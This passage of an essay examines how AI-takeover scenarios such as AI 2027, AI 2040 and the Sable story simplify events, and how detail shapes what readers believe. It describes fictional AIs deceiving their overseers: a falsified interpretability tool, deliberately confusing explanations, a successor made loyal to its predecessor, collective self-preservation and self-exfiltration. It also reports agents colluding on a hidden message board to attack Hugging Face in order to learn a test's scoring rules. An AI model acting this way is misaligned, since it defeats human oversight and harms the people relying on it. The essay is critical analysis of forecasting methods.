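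AI 2027 also uses Yudkowsky's three tricks, though they may not have been intended as tricks. By the time the safety team becomes suspicious of Agent-4, OpenBrain has already put it in charge of the company's cybersecurity, which is what an AI with something to hide would need. A real company might well do this, since Agent-4 is its best hacker. The puzzles are also manageable. According to the story, persuading the committee isn't particularly difficult, because its members decided months earlier that things were probably fine. And when Agent-4 has to make its successor loyal to itself, a technical problem that OpenBrain's researchers have failed to solve for their own AIs, AI 2027 says only that it is "up to the challenge".

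In some places, *AI 2027* does describe the method an AI uses. Agent-4 learns to understand its own workings by studying tiny neural networks, finding out which techniques still work on larger ones, and then applying those techniques to itself. An appendix describes this in four steps, starting from research that people already do. According to a note in the PDF edition, Agent-5 reassures its overseers by building them a tool for reading its thoughts. The tool is accurate in every test but falsely reports that Agent-5's real thoughts are harmless. Both methods are clever but within human ability, since five people came up with them for the scenario.

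The team chose not to claim that a superintelligence could talk anyone into anything, partly because readers would be sceptical. Agent-5 does ordinary lobbying and office politics instead. The team's best defence is that the story would make sense as written even if Agent-5 were only as good at these things as a typical corporate lobbyist.

A plan the writer can think of sets a lower bound on a smarter AI's chances of success. Suppose the writer finds a plan that would give the AI a 30 percent chance of taking control. A smarter AI could use that plan too, and would choose a different one only if it expected that to work better, so its chances should be at least 30 percent. A story based on the writer's plan is therefore useful evidence about the danger, even though the AI would probably do something the writer never thought of.

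But the argument works only if the plan would succeed 30 percent of the time. A writer who simply decides that a good idea works, as novelists do, hasn't established a lower bound. The mundane parts of the story, such as whether a committee would accept that evidence, therefore deserve the most scrutiny, because they concern people and readers can judge them without knowing anything about superintelligence.

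Yudkowsky and Nate Soares handled the same difficulty differently in the story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They explain in *Why did you pick this setup?*, a page on the book's website, that they tried to show that their AI, Sable, had many options and that the story follows one of them arbitrarily. They also set the story as early as possible to make it easier to write, since a later date would have required them to invent more technology. They were unsure whether such a situation would arise that soon.

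Giving Sable several options is an honest way to write about a mind whose choice the writers can't predict. It also strengthens the argument that Sable would succeed, if the options are independent. If ten independent routes each have a 20 percent chance of working, there is an 89 percent chance that at least one works (1 − 0.8¹⁰). But if every route begins with Sable copying itself out of a data centre unnoticed, and that step has only a 30 percent chance of working, the overall chance of success can't exceed 30 percent, however many routes there are.

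Yudkowsky and Soares claim that the end is predictable because almost all paths lead to ruin. They list other ways the story could have started, including years of stalled progress followed by a new algorithm, and a slow build-up with no breakthrough. One story can't establish that claim, and they say that ten or a hundred would be more convincing, but that they lacked the time and space. They rely instead on the arguments in the first part of their book. The Sable story gives readers who reject those arguments little reason to change their minds.

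*AI 2040* has something like Vinge's Zones, except that governments impose the limit instead of nature. The first principle of its plan, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, is to buy time by banning rapid intelligence explosions driven by automated AI research. The team recommends the ban because they think it is safer, but it also lets them describe most of the 2030s without having to say what a superintelligence would do.

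### Whether people could still follow events

Some researchers doubt that scenario writers will face Vinge's wall. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, published the essay *AI as Normal Technology* in April 2025, the same month as *AI 2027*. They think AI could change society as much as electricity did, but over decades, because companies have to turn new methods into products and their customers then have to change how they work. Factories took decades to gain much from electric motors, since owners first had to redesign the buildings around them. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to stay in control of AI, and much of human work to be directing and checking it.

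If they are right, a writer can describe the future of AI in ordinary terms. The writer would need to understand hospitals, insurance, labour law and procurement, which is difficult, but no more so than for earlier inventions. Even AIs that beat everyone at some tasks would not necessarily make events hard to follow. Chess programs have been far stronger than any human for many years, and a journalist can still explain what has happened to chess.

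*AI 2027* includes some of the slow adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor expect. In its story, bureaucracy delays the Pentagon's use of OpenBrain's AIs in late 2026, and even in 2028 the approval of new medicines is faster than ever but still "excruciatingly slow". But the intelligence explosion happens inside one company that needs few outside customers to change their habits, so slow adoption elsewhere wouldn't prevent it. Narayanan and Kapoor's view is a more serious challenge to the next part of the story, in which Agent-5 gains power because officials and generals come to depend on it within months. Anyone who knows how government departments buy software can help to judge that challenge.

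A recent case in mathematics suggests that people can sometimes understand what a superior mind produces. The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about quantum computers, implies that on most random inputs, a quantum computer can't answer a yes-or-no question with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs. *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (The Quantum Insider, November 2026) reported that the research system of a startup called Physical Superintelligence, running an unreleased Anthropic model, found a proof in early November 2026, on the third day of a run. Scott Aaronson wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (November 2026) that human experts had gone through the proof and understood it.

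This supports Hanson more than Vinge. Human experts had failed to find the proof but could follow it once they had it. Finding an idea is often much harder than understanding it, so a mind could be far better than people at discovering ideas and people could still understand its explanations.

Mathematics is probably the most favourable case, however. Each step of a proof follows from earlier ones by rules that mathematicians already accept, and Lean, a program that checks proofs, had also certified this one. A plan to win over the Senate has no such steps, and even people who understood every part of it might not see what it was for. Nobody was trying to hide the proof from the experts, either. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 tells OpenBrain's staff that its research is too complicated for humans and gives them needlessly confusing explanations. Only some of the research really is too complicated,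 according to a note, and the staff can't tell which parts.

The experts' success also would not have helped anyone writing a scenario beforehand. In 2025, a writer could have predicted that an AI would prove the conjecture the following year, but could not have included the proof without solving the problem first. The writer would have had to describe the result and the experts' reaction, and leave out the method.

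## What writers leave out or simplify so that readers can follow

Scenario writers have to leave out what they can't work out, such as a superintelligence's best ideas. They also leave out much that they could have written, because readers would get lost or stop believing the story. In *Why did you pick this setup?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say they expect the real future to be full of messy accidents, each of which would strain belief in a story. They therefore call the story they chose "more plausible, and thus less realistic".

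A recent event shows what they mean. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning the test's scoring rules, which an editor would probably have considered too weak a motive for a novel.

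Yudkowsky and Soares also think a faithful story would be hard to follow, because real events don't follow a plot. It would be full of unexplained details that lead nowhere. They add that even if they could foresee exactly what will happen, it might not make the best story for understanding the general forces at work.

Readers can learn from a simplified scenario how a disaster might work, but not how likely it is. Medical textbooks simplify in a similar way when they describe a typical case of pneumonia rather than a real patient who also has gout and a bad hip. Students learn to recognise pneumonia from the typical case, but nobody would use it to estimate how many patients recover.

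Yudkowsky and Soares imagine going back 100 years to describe today's world, to show how strange a faithful account could be. Most people in 1925, they write, had never listened to the radio, driven a car or seen a refrigerator. To explain social media, globalisation or obesity, the visitor would have to describe many connected technologies and change how the listener saw the world.

Suppose a visitor from 2025 tries to explain obesity to someone in 1925 who thinks of poverty as hunger. The visitor says that food became so cheap that many poor people now weigh too much, and that companies make fortunes selling drugs that reduce appetite. The listener might reasonably think this is a joke. The visitor could instead say that people in 2025 live longer, own cars and carry telephones in their pockets. This is true and easy to follow, but the listener will imagine life in 1925 with better technology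 and miss changes like those in food and poverty.

A gap like this can open in much less than a century. Kokotajlo and Lifland, in *Footnotes*, the notes to *AI 2027*, point out that the language models of 2022 would have seemed like science fiction in 2012, as would the agents of 2026 in 2022. In their story, government officials in 2027 deal with an AI they would have found just as incredible a year earlier. A writer who describes an intelligence explosion has to take readers across several such gaps in a few chapters.

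### Fewer actors and fewer causes

Most scenario writers cut the number of characters. *AI 2027* follows two AI companies, the American OpenBrain and the Chinese DeepCent, both fictional so as not to single out a real company. It places OpenBrain's rivals three to nine months behind it, and DeepCent stands in for DeepSeek, Tencent, Alibaba and others. If *n* actors all deal with one another, they have *n*(*n* − 1)/2 relationships, so two companies and two governments have six, while ten companies and five governments have 105, too many for any reader to follow.

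Each of these actors also tends to behave like a single person. In *AI 2027*, the American government is mostly the president and his advisers. Kokotajlo and Lifland explain in a note that Congress and the courts are too slow, too divided or too deferential to the president, and too poorly informed to stop OpenBrain and the White House. This prediction may be right, but it covers hundreds of legislators and judges in only a couple of lines.

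This simplification matters more in *AI 2040*, because its plan requires two governments to reach an agreement. Critics have objected that the scenario treats China as a single party. A treaty that made Chinese citizens much richer might also weaken Xi Jinping and the officials who would have to sign it. When AI Futures Project announced the scenario, one reader made a similar complaint about the American side, arguing that politicians may not connect AI with China at all, and that a president who thought the AI companies were too powerful might take them over.

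AI 2027 also simplifies its AIs. Agent-4 is hundreds of thousands of copies, but the story mostly treats them as one character. Kokotajlo and Lifland defend this by arguing that the copies are much more alike than the members of any human organisation and hardly form factions. Individual copies don't mind OpenBrain shutting them down, since that happens all the time in ordinary research, but the collective tries to preserve itself.

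Other notes in AI 2027 make the AIs' unity harder to accept. In two months, the Agent-4 collective goes through about a decade's worth of history, in which new ideas spread and mutate. Agent-5 is faster still, and its collective goes through about a century's worth in six months, enough time for institutions to rise and fall and new ideologies to form. A human movement would probably split several times in a century like that. Perhaps AIs would be less likely to split, but the plot depends on their staying united, because a single dissenting faction could warn OpenBrain.

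Writers leave out causes as well as characters. Nearly everything in *AI 2027* follows from the automation of AI research. According to a note, the American government's top priority in early 2027 is whatever crisis is happening, such as an arms buildup around Taiwan, a new war in the Middle East or political upheaval at home. The writers expect such crises, but the story proceeds as if none of them disrupted AI development. An arms buildup around Taiwan easily could have, since most advanced AI chips are made there.

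Readers of *AI 2040* have asked what happened to brain implants and gene editing, since the story's world has AIs as capable as the best human experts for years. Kokotajlo replied that he would probably have written a different scenario if he expected implants to raise human intelligence very much. Expecting a technology to have little effect is a good reason to leave it out, but omitting a cause the writer considers important just to make the story easier to follow would mislead readers.

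Many cuts do no harm. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect OpenBrain to release new models more often than the story shows, but they leave out the minor ones for brevity. This omission is unlikely to change any reader's opinion of the danger.

### Turning points and endings

In *AI 2027*, the fate of humanity depends on a 6–4 committee vote that would have gone the other way if two members had changed their minds. This lets readers see exactly where things might have gone differently and argue about what they would have done.

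People might also lose control of AI without any such meeting. Yudkowsky and Soares sketch one alternative in which AI spreads gradually through the economy. The AIs often do something slightly different from what people wanted, and people patch each problem as it appears. This mostly works until "some Tuesday that starts out like any other", when the AIs become capable of pushing humanity aside. Nobody notices, so a writer has no scene to build up to. A government official who expects a whistleblower and an emergency vote might wait for those signs and never see them.

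The need to end a story can also affect the dates in it. In *AI 2040*, people give carefully tested AIs the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons in about 2040, and an intelligence explosion begins soon afterwards. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander, speaking for himself, says that the explosion comes so soon "just for narrative flow". He thinks waiting would be much less risky by then, and that if the AIs needed until 2100 to be sure of their work, people should give them that time.

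### Moving the strange parts out of sight

The *AI 2040* team also considered what would happen after superintelligence, including how people would divide up the rest of the universe. According to Alexander, they cut this from the main text because they worried that policymakers in Washington would find it too weird to read about the type of auction used to divide up galaxies. They put it in an epilogue and a supplement instead. AI Futures Project lists the supplement under "Speculative Analysis" on the scenario's website, separately from the supplements on the plan's policies.

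Writers have an understandable reason to leave out material that might make readers give up. An official might learn from *AI 2040* how inspectors could check a foreign data centre, but not if she stops reading when it mentions galaxies.

The way the epilogue divides the universe could affect the rest of the plan. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality*, an essay by a reader who otherwise admires the scenario, objects that people in the epilogue can sell their claims to distant galaxies, so whoever is rich when superintelligence arrives can buy up other people's shares for good. The essay compares this to Russia after the fall of the Soviet Union, when ordinary citizens received shares in state companies and mostly sold them cheaply. Within a decade, a few people controlled the companies.

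The essay also argues that people who expect a permanent division will grab as much as they can beforehand and oppose any safety measure that might delay their gains. It says the supplement's writers see a similar danger: if people expect bargaining power to decide who gets what, they will spend the intelligence explosion competing for position instead of cooperating. If so, expectations about how galaxies will be divided could make a treaty in 2029 harder to keep, a possibility that readers of the main text alone would not think to ask about.

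The team and its allies made smaller adjustments for the same reason. Alexander says someone warned him against the term "UBI" (universal basic income), and the scenario calls its payments a citizen's dividend. He also says rapid growth would bring dangers that he won't name because readers would accuse him of being implausible. Kokotajlo told readers he was somewhat reluctant to discuss enhancing human intelligence because the topic upsets people, although he also thinks it matters less than they do.

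In one essay, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicts a century of technological progress in a decade but tries to avoid "sci-fi baggage". Kokotajlo and Lifland praise the essay in their notes to *AI 2027*, but remark that what people can respectably say about AI seems to shift just fast enough to stay slightly ahead of what already exists. A writer who stays within that limit will always describe a future only slightly stranger than the present, even if they expect a much stranger one.

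Moving material to a supplement is better than deleting it, since critics can still find it and object. But writers who keep everything may lose readers. *A Short Summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, also by an admirer, calls the scenario long and "inaccessible to all except the most committed of readers", largely because it has no executive summary. AI Futures Project had warned that summaries would not do it justice, since the point was to work things out step by step. Anyone put off by the full version will rely on somebody else's summary, which will probably leave out much more than the scenario does.

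### Reading AI 2027 as science fiction

Some readers have discussed *AI 2027* as science fiction, and it fits the description quite well. It starts from one premise, that AI can greatly speed up AI research, and works out the consequences. The scenario resembles the future histories of Olaf Stapledon, a 1930s British novelist who wrote about whole species with hardly any individual characters.

The race ending uses an old plot, the treacherous adviser. A king relies on a brilliant minister who secretly serves his own ends, and the king finds out too late. The plot only works if the minister has a hidden aim, the king can't check his advice, and nobody equally clever can warn the king.

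*AI 2027* depends on all three conditions, and readers can question each one. Agent-4 has goals of its own, which was one of several possibilities. OpenBrain's staff can no longer follow its research. Nobody equally clever warns them, because Agent-2, a much weaker AI, does most of the monitoring of Agent-5. The company could have avoided this last problem by having a rival's AI check the work, though that AI might also have had hidden aims.

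The race ending is also a story of hubris, in which people ignore a warning and suffer for it. It assumes that there will be a warning and that somebody will still be able to act on it. The slowdown ending is closer to the story of a genie in a bottle, in which a very powerful being does what its owners want. It assumes that people can make a superintelligence obedient within months.

Neither ending explores the possibility that nobody could ever control a superintelligence. One narrative reason to leave this out is that the committee's choice of method would no longer matter, because people could only refuse to build a superintelligence or build it and die. Kokotajlo's team had other reasons for writing a hopeful ending, so they may not have left it out for the sake of the story. But a reader could finish both endings without noticing that they assume a superintelligence can be controlled.

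Readers of *AI 2027* may accept a step in its argument because they recognise the plot from older stories, such as those about a king's treacherous minister. They could guard against this by asking whether the step would still convince someone who had never heard such stories. The resemblance doesn't make the scenario wrong, since kings have had treacherous ministers and things described in science fiction have often happened later.

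### The pressures on fiction

Avin gives four reasons to distrust fiction about AI: the need to entertain, the pressure to give AI a body, the lack of accountability, and the narrow range of people who write it. All four also affect research scenarios, to varying degrees.

Trying to entertain people can distort a story because audiences tend to dislike complexity and enjoy extremes, and neither taste has much to do with what will happen. The AI 2027 team didn't need to sell tickets, but they wanted people to read to the end. They credit Alexander with the fun parts of the story and themselves with the boring ones. The endings are extreme, though the writers would say this is because superintelligence would have extreme effects.

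Novelists and film-makers give AI a body because a body is easier to picture than an algorithm or a computer network. Research scenarios mostly avoid this. AI 2027 presents Agent-4 as software in a data centre, but gives it a name, a personality and a single will, which also make it easier to imagine and could be just as misleading.

Avin writes that fiction as a whole represents many points of view, but not everyone's, and that a few very popular works get most of the attention. Research scenarios probably represent a narrower range, because there are so few of them. *AI 2027* had five authors, who came mainly from AI safety, AI policy and forecasting. CFG drew on a panel of outside experts and on staff with experience of foresight work in the European Union. The EU plays a large part in CFG's work, whereas Kokotajlo and Lifland mention in a note that the EU has fallen behind because OpenBrain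 hasn't released its best models there.

Outside comments on the drafts of *AI 2027* helped, but reviewers generally correct a story rather than replace it with one of their own. The scenario's popularity adds to the pressure toward a single story. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), introducing an interview with Kokotajlo on the 80,000 Hours Podcast, say that millions of people have read it, including Vice President JD Vance. It may be the only detailed account of the future of AI that many of them ever read.

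Research scenarios do much better on accountability. Kokotajlo and his co-authors signed their names to dated predictions so that people could check years later who was right. It is harder to hold writers to account for what they left out, because if a scenario hardly mentions Congress, readers have little about Congress to check.

Avin adds that misleading fiction may do only limited harm, because experts who try to predict the future of AI also tend to do quite poorly.

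### Change without a decisive event

Some researchers expect that as AIs take over more work, culture and government, institutions will gradually stop serving human interests, and people will lose influence without a coup or robot army. This process, called gradual disempowerment, is very hard to turn into a story.

A town council might start using AI to write its minutes. A few years later, AI assesses planning applications, and then it drafts the budget. Each step saves money, and the councillors approve all of them. After 15 years, they are signing documents that none of them could have written or can properly check. They have lost control of the town gradually rather than at any one meeting. If the council's real influence fell by 7 percent a year, it would halve in about ten years, without a drop in any one year big enough to make the news.

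Accounts of gradual disempowerment tend to describe systems and trends instead of characters and events, because the process consists of thousands of similar small decisions. Covering these decisions with a chapter for every month, as in *AI 2027*, would make the story tedious. A writer could describe only the first year and the last, but readers would want to know what happened in between.

Writers can easily leave out people who object. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticizes two well-known accounts from 2025 for this. One, by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, describes how manipulation, surveillance, unemployment and other harms from AI could build up and reinforce one another until society collapses. The other, by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes people losing influence over the economy, culture and the state as AIs outperform them in each. Jedlička credits both with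 taking society seriously, but complains that nearly all the feedback they describe makes matters worse and that hardly anyone fights back.

Jedlička names five groups of social mechanisms that could change the outcome:

- People respond to what they believe about AI, which may differ from what it is really doing. A rumour can ruin a sound bank if enough customers withdraw their money.
- Those who lose out can organise, and so can those whose jobs depend on AI.
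- Early choices can become hard to reverse. British railways still use a gauge that Parliament settled on in 1846.
- America, China and the EU have different institutions, so AI may spread through them at different speeds.
- Some people will grow attached to AI companions, while others will resent AIs that tell them what to do.

Textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Jedlička takes such episodes as evidence that people are unlikely to give up control to machines without a serious fight. But Jedlička concedes that their direct effects were often short-lived, which suggests that a fight may not be enough. The episodes are better evidence that a realistic story would contain conflict than that it would end differently.

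Jedlička also suggests that the main upheaval might come before the technology. If enough people believe that superintelligence is close, their reaction could change or stop its development. Jedlička calls this a social singularity. A frightening enough scenario might therefore lead people to prevent what it predicts.

Writing a scenario that accounts for these criticisms is harder than making them, because the five groups of mechanisms can combine in many ways and Jedlička doesn't offer a procedure for choosing among the combinations.

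Jedlička thinks *AI 2027* may be closer to reality in one respect, since it includes a confrontation between America and China. The confrontation may be there partly because *AI 2027* is a story, and a plot needs opponents. A storyteller is therefore less likely than a systems theorist to forget about conflict. But the important conflicts in *AI 2027* are between governments, companies and AIs. Members of the public protest and tell pollsters that they dislike OpenBrain, but this changes little.

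Kokotajlo seems aware of the difficulty. In the interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he discusses a point in *AI 2040* when only 8 percent of Americans still have jobs. He says that people have plenty of money, everything is cheap, and robots have built them nice new homes. He is much vaguer about social life. He expects today's political factions to disappear and new ones to form around different quarrels, but considers such things hard to predict. Writers can't calculate what people will argue about in the way they can calculate how many homes a million robots could build.

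### When many paths share one ending

If almost all paths lead to ruin, as Yudkowsky and Soares claim, a story could get the details wrong and still be right about the ending, which would answer most of these complaints. Similarly, most rain that falls in the Danube basin ends up in the Black Sea, wherever in the basin it lands. But in southern Germany, rain that falls a short distance away flows into the Rhine and ends up in the North Sea. To judge whether a story's details matter, we would need to know where the boundary between different outcomes lies.

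In a scenario, this means asking whether anything the writer left out would change the ending. Suppose a story leaves out public resistance to AI. The overall probability of ruin is

P(ruin) = P(resistance) × P(ruin given resistance) + P(no resistance) × P(ruin given no resistance).

Suppose there is a 50 percent chance of serious resistance, and a 90 percent chance of ruin without it. If resistance lowers the chance of ruin only to 85 percent, the overall chance of ruin is 87.5 percent, and a scenario that leaves resistance out misleads readers only slightly. If resistance lowers it to 40 percent, the overall chance is 65 percent, and the same omission is badly misleading.

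To defend a simplification this way, a writer would have to show that the ending hardly changes when the missing factors are put back, both one at a time and several at once. Rival companies or an alarmed public might make no difference alone, but an alarmed public with a safer company to turn to might make a large one. People who doubt the conclusion should write some of the variations, because a writer who expects disaster will tend to write versions that end in disaster.

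Yudkowsky and Soares invite doubters to write an equally detailed story in which everything goes well. In their experience, such stories rely on AI that is unrealistically powerless or unrealistically easy to align (to give the goals its makers intend). This is the right kind of test, but they also judge what counts as unrealistic.

Other writers have written a wider range of endings, such as the ten in CFG's *Advanced AI Possible Futures*. That range is only weak evidence against Yudkowsky and Soares, because CFG set out to show a variety of futures.

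Kokotajlo's own estimates challenge the general claim more strongly. Rodriguez and Cox report that he puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15 percent if governments carry out the plan in *AI 2040*. Under current conditions, he thinks AIs would more likely than not turn on people. If he is right, the ending depends heavily on whether America and China reach an agreement, and a story that treats each government as a single person may simplify the part that matters most.

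Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that their claim is narrower, as the title of their book suggests: if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like today's methods, everyone dies, and a treaty would help only by stopping people from building it. On this view, parliaments, protests and rival companies affect whether anyone builds a superintelligence but not what happens afterwards, so the story could safely leave out politics after that point. Yudkowsky and Soares would still need to explain why nobody had stopped the company earlier, and the political details of that earlier period could change the ending.

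## How detail changes what readers believe

Each detail added to a scenario makes the whole story less likely to come true, but it can also make readers more likely to believe it. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman demonstrated this in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), for which they questioned 115 people at a forecasting conference in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work.

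One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations. By the conjunction rule, the second probability can't be higher than the first, yet the second group's average estimate was more than three times as high. This mistake of judging a combination of events more likely than one of those events is called the conjunction fallacy.

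Tversky and Kahneman found similar but smaller effects when they asked 245 Canadian students one question about oil and another about a flood. The table gives geometric means, a kind of average that keeps a few very high answers from dominating.

| Event in 1983 | Cause added for the other group | Estimate for the event alone | Estimate with the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| US and Soviet Union suspend relations | Soviet invasion of Poland | 0.14% | 0.47% |
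| American oil consumption falls by 30% | Dramatic rise in oil prices | 0.22% | 0.36% |
| Flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people | Earthquake in California | 2.2% | 3.1% |

These results show that the estimates are inconsistent, but not which of them is wrong. Poland was under martial law in 1982, and forecasters who saw only the question about diplomatic relations may not have considered the situation there. If so, their estimate may have been too low, and mentioning an invasion may have partly corrected for this. A detailed scenario could likewise help readers who underestimate a danger because they can't think of any way it could happen. Still, it would be a mistake to believe that the detailed version is more likely than the plain one.

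The effect also depends on the kind of detail. Tversky and Kahneman suspected that rising prices made less difference to the oil question because people think of prices anyway when they imagine consumption falling. In another experiment, they described a secretive businessman under police investigation and asked students to rank the police's possible conclusions by likelihood. When one conclusion was that he had killed an employee, 23 percent ranked it above his being a drug addict. Adding that he did it to stop the employee talking to the police raised the share to 50 percent, although he might have killed the employee for many other reasons.

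According to Tversky and Kahneman, adding a motive tends to make an action seem more likely if the motive explains the action well, seems fairly likely in itself and isn't the first one people would think of. Good scenario writers look for such motives. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's competitors call for regulation because they are losing the race. Readers may find this more believable than a bare statement that some AI companies will call for regulation, even though the bare statement is at least as likely to be true because it covers every motive they might have.

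Offering money doesn't remove the error. Tversky and Kahneman described a die with four green faces and two red ones, and asked students to choose a sequence of colours. A student would win $25 if the chosen sequence appeared somewhere in 20 rolls. One option was red, green, red, red, red. Another was the same sequence with an extra green at the start. The longer sequence can't appear without the shorter one, and at any given point in the rolls it is a third less likely:

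shorter sequence: (1/3)⁴ × (2/3) ≈ 0.8 percent

longer sequence: (1/3)⁴ × (2/3)² ≈ 0.5 percent.

But the longer one looks more like what a mostly green die would produce, and 65 percent of the students playing for real money chose it.

The wording of the question matters a great deal. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had a heart attack. Sixty-five percent of the students wrongly gave the second group a higher figure. The error rate fell to 31 percent when the researchers first asked what percentage of the men were over 55, to 25 percent when they asked how many of 100 men belonged to each group, and to 11 percent when they made both changes.

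Some psychologists have argued that part of the effect comes from people interpreting such questions as they would in ordinary conversation, rather than from faulty reasoning about chance. Tversky and Kahneman tested several such explanations and rejected them, but they acknowledged that they had designed their problems to produce errors, so we can't infer from their error rates how often readers of a real scenario make this mistake. The health survey suggests an easy precaution for scenario writers, which is to ask readers to picture 100 possible futures and say in how many the main event happens, then in how many it happens the way the story describes.

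### Why a detailed story seems likely

One explanation is the simulation heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people judge how likely an event is by how easily they can imagine it. People may overestimate the chance of a burglary if they can quickly picture a burglar climbing through the kitchen window, or underestimate it if they can't picture how a burglar would get in.

Even briefly imagining an event can make it seem more likely. Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked 97 students before the 1976 US presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Students who imagined Carter winning thought his victory was more likely than students who imagined Ford winning did. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or bad season for a college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely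 to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but the two groups' predictions of the team's win-loss record didn't differ.

Carroll also asked some of the students to explain the event they had imagined, and this made no further difference. That is slightly surprising, because adding a cause had a large effect in the Istanbul experiment. A cause may matter mainly because it helps people imagine the event. Carroll's students could easily imagine an election victory without one, whereas a diplomatic crisis is harder to imagine without knowing what led to it.

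Reynolds and co-authors describe a 1982 study by Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter in which people imagined winning a contest or being arrested. Participants came to believe more strongly that these things could happen to them, and the exercise also affected whether they later went along with requests.

If people judge how likely an event is by how easily they can imagine it, they should also underestimate events that are hard to imagine. A scenario about superintelligence may make a committee meeting or a stolen computer file seem too likely, because readers can easily picture them. Readers may still underestimate an attack by a method no human has thought of, because the writer couldn't describe it. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* acknowledges that writers are also at risk of this bias, since they have spent longer imagining the story than anyone else.

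Support theory, which Tversky developed with Derek Koehler in the 1990s, explains a related error. It holds that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. Each description has a certain amount of support, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems to the person judging. The judged probability of A rather than B is

P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)),

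where *s* stands for support. Describing an event in separate parts usually increases its total support, because each part reminds people of evidence they would otherwise have overlooked. "Death from an accident" gets less support than "death from a car crash, a fall, a fire, drowning or some other accident", although the two descriptions cover the same deaths.

Suppose a reader considers four possible futures for AI, of which exactly one will happen, and each has a support of 1 when described in detail. To judge how likely one future is, the reader compares it with "something else", which covers the other three. "Something else" should therefore have a support of 3, but because it is vague, it gets only 2. The reader then gives that one future a probability of 1/(1 + 2), or 33 percent. If the reader judges all four this way, the probabilities add up to 133 percent. With only two futures,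 they add up to 100 percent, because "something else" then means one specific alternative.

Philip Tetlock found a similar pattern among experts on politics. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he describes exercises in which specialists worked through scenarios for several possible futures, only one of which could happen. Afterwards, the probabilities they gave these futures added up to well over 100 percent. The effect was strongest among the experts he calls foxes, who draw on many different ideas and were generally the better forecasters. They seem to have been good at imagining how almost anything could happen, which is what scenario exercises encourage.

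Dividing each probability by the total makes them add up to 100 percent. In the example above, each future would return to 25 percent. But this correction reduces every estimate by the same proportion, even if only one story was unusually vivid, and it gives no probability to futures that nobody listed.

A reader can also become absorbed in a story and stop looking for faults in it. In a 2000 study, Melanie Green and Timothy Brock used several texts, including a story about a psychiatric patient who kills a girl in a shopping mall. The more absorbed readers were, the more they agreed with beliefs the story suggested and the fewer false notes they noticed. Telling readers that the story was fiction made little difference. People who already held those beliefs may have become absorbed more easily, which could explain part of the link.

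Absorption matters for *AI 2027* because Alexander rewrote the whole draft to make it more engaging. The website's expandable notes may partly offset this, since a reader who opens one has to pause the story to read an argument. But the readers most absorbed in the story are probably the least likely to open them.

These explanations suggest different remedies. If readers believe a story because it is easy to imagine, they should try to imagine the opposite outcome just as vividly. If they neglect the alternatives, they should list them and check that the probabilities of all the outcomes add up to 100 percent. Neither remedy would help much with absorption. The best precaution against that may be to read a plain summary of the claims before the story.

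### The case against detailed storylines

Granger Morgan, who studies energy policy and expert judgement, argues that detailed storylines mislead the analysts who rely on them. People who plan power stations or climate policy need projections of energy use decades ahead, and past projections have been overconfident. Analysts often try to show the uncertainty by writing several plausible storylines, usually without giving probabilities. Morgan thinks this often leaves people instead with too narrow a view of what could happen.

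The argument depends on two effects of detail. A detailed storyline seems more probable, and it makes other routes to the same outcome harder to imagine. For example, someone who has just read a detailed account of how cheap solar power halves a country's emissions may forget that a long recession, new nuclear plants or the closure of heavy industry could have the same result.

A reader can therefore overestimate a story and underestimate its ending at the same time. Suppose the exact events of a scenario have a 2 percent chance, and other routes to the same ending have a combined chance of 30 percent. A reader who gives the story 10 percent and the other routes 15 percent would overestimate the story fivefold, yet give the ending 25 percent instead of 32 percent. A reader of *AI 2027* could make the same mistake by giving too much probability to the Agent-4 story and too little to the other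 ways people might lose control of AI.

Tversky and Kahneman also warn that judging probabilities by scenarios favours outcomes reached through a series of likely steps, such as a plan succeeding, over equally probable outcomes that can happen in many unlikely ways, such as a plan failing. For example, a project manager can easily describe how a bridge would open on time, but may underestimate the chance of a delay because it could have any of a hundred causes, each too improbable to describe separately.

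Morgan's argument is persuasive as a warning, but the experiments behind it mostly concern short descriptions of events, not long storylines. The forecasters in Istanbul each read a single sentence, and nobody asked them to compare several futures. Energy analysts usually have a set of storylines, so evidence on sets of scenarios is more relevant to the dispute.

### Evidence that scenarios can help

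In 1993, Paul Schoemaker published some of the most important evidence in favour of scenarios. In two of his four experiments, business students gave ranges for uncertain quantities they had chosen, such as a company's future profit margin or market share. Their ranges became wider after they worked with scenarios, which was probably an improvement because people's ranges are usually too narrow.

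Schoemaker suggests that scenarios use one bias to counter another. Someone who expects a company's market share to stay around 20 percent may give a range of 18 to 22 percent. A vivid story about a new competitor makes a fall to 12 percent seem likelier, and one about a rival's bankruptcy does the same for a rise to 28 percent. The conjunction fallacy makes both stories too believable, but together they can lead the person to give a wider, more realistic range.

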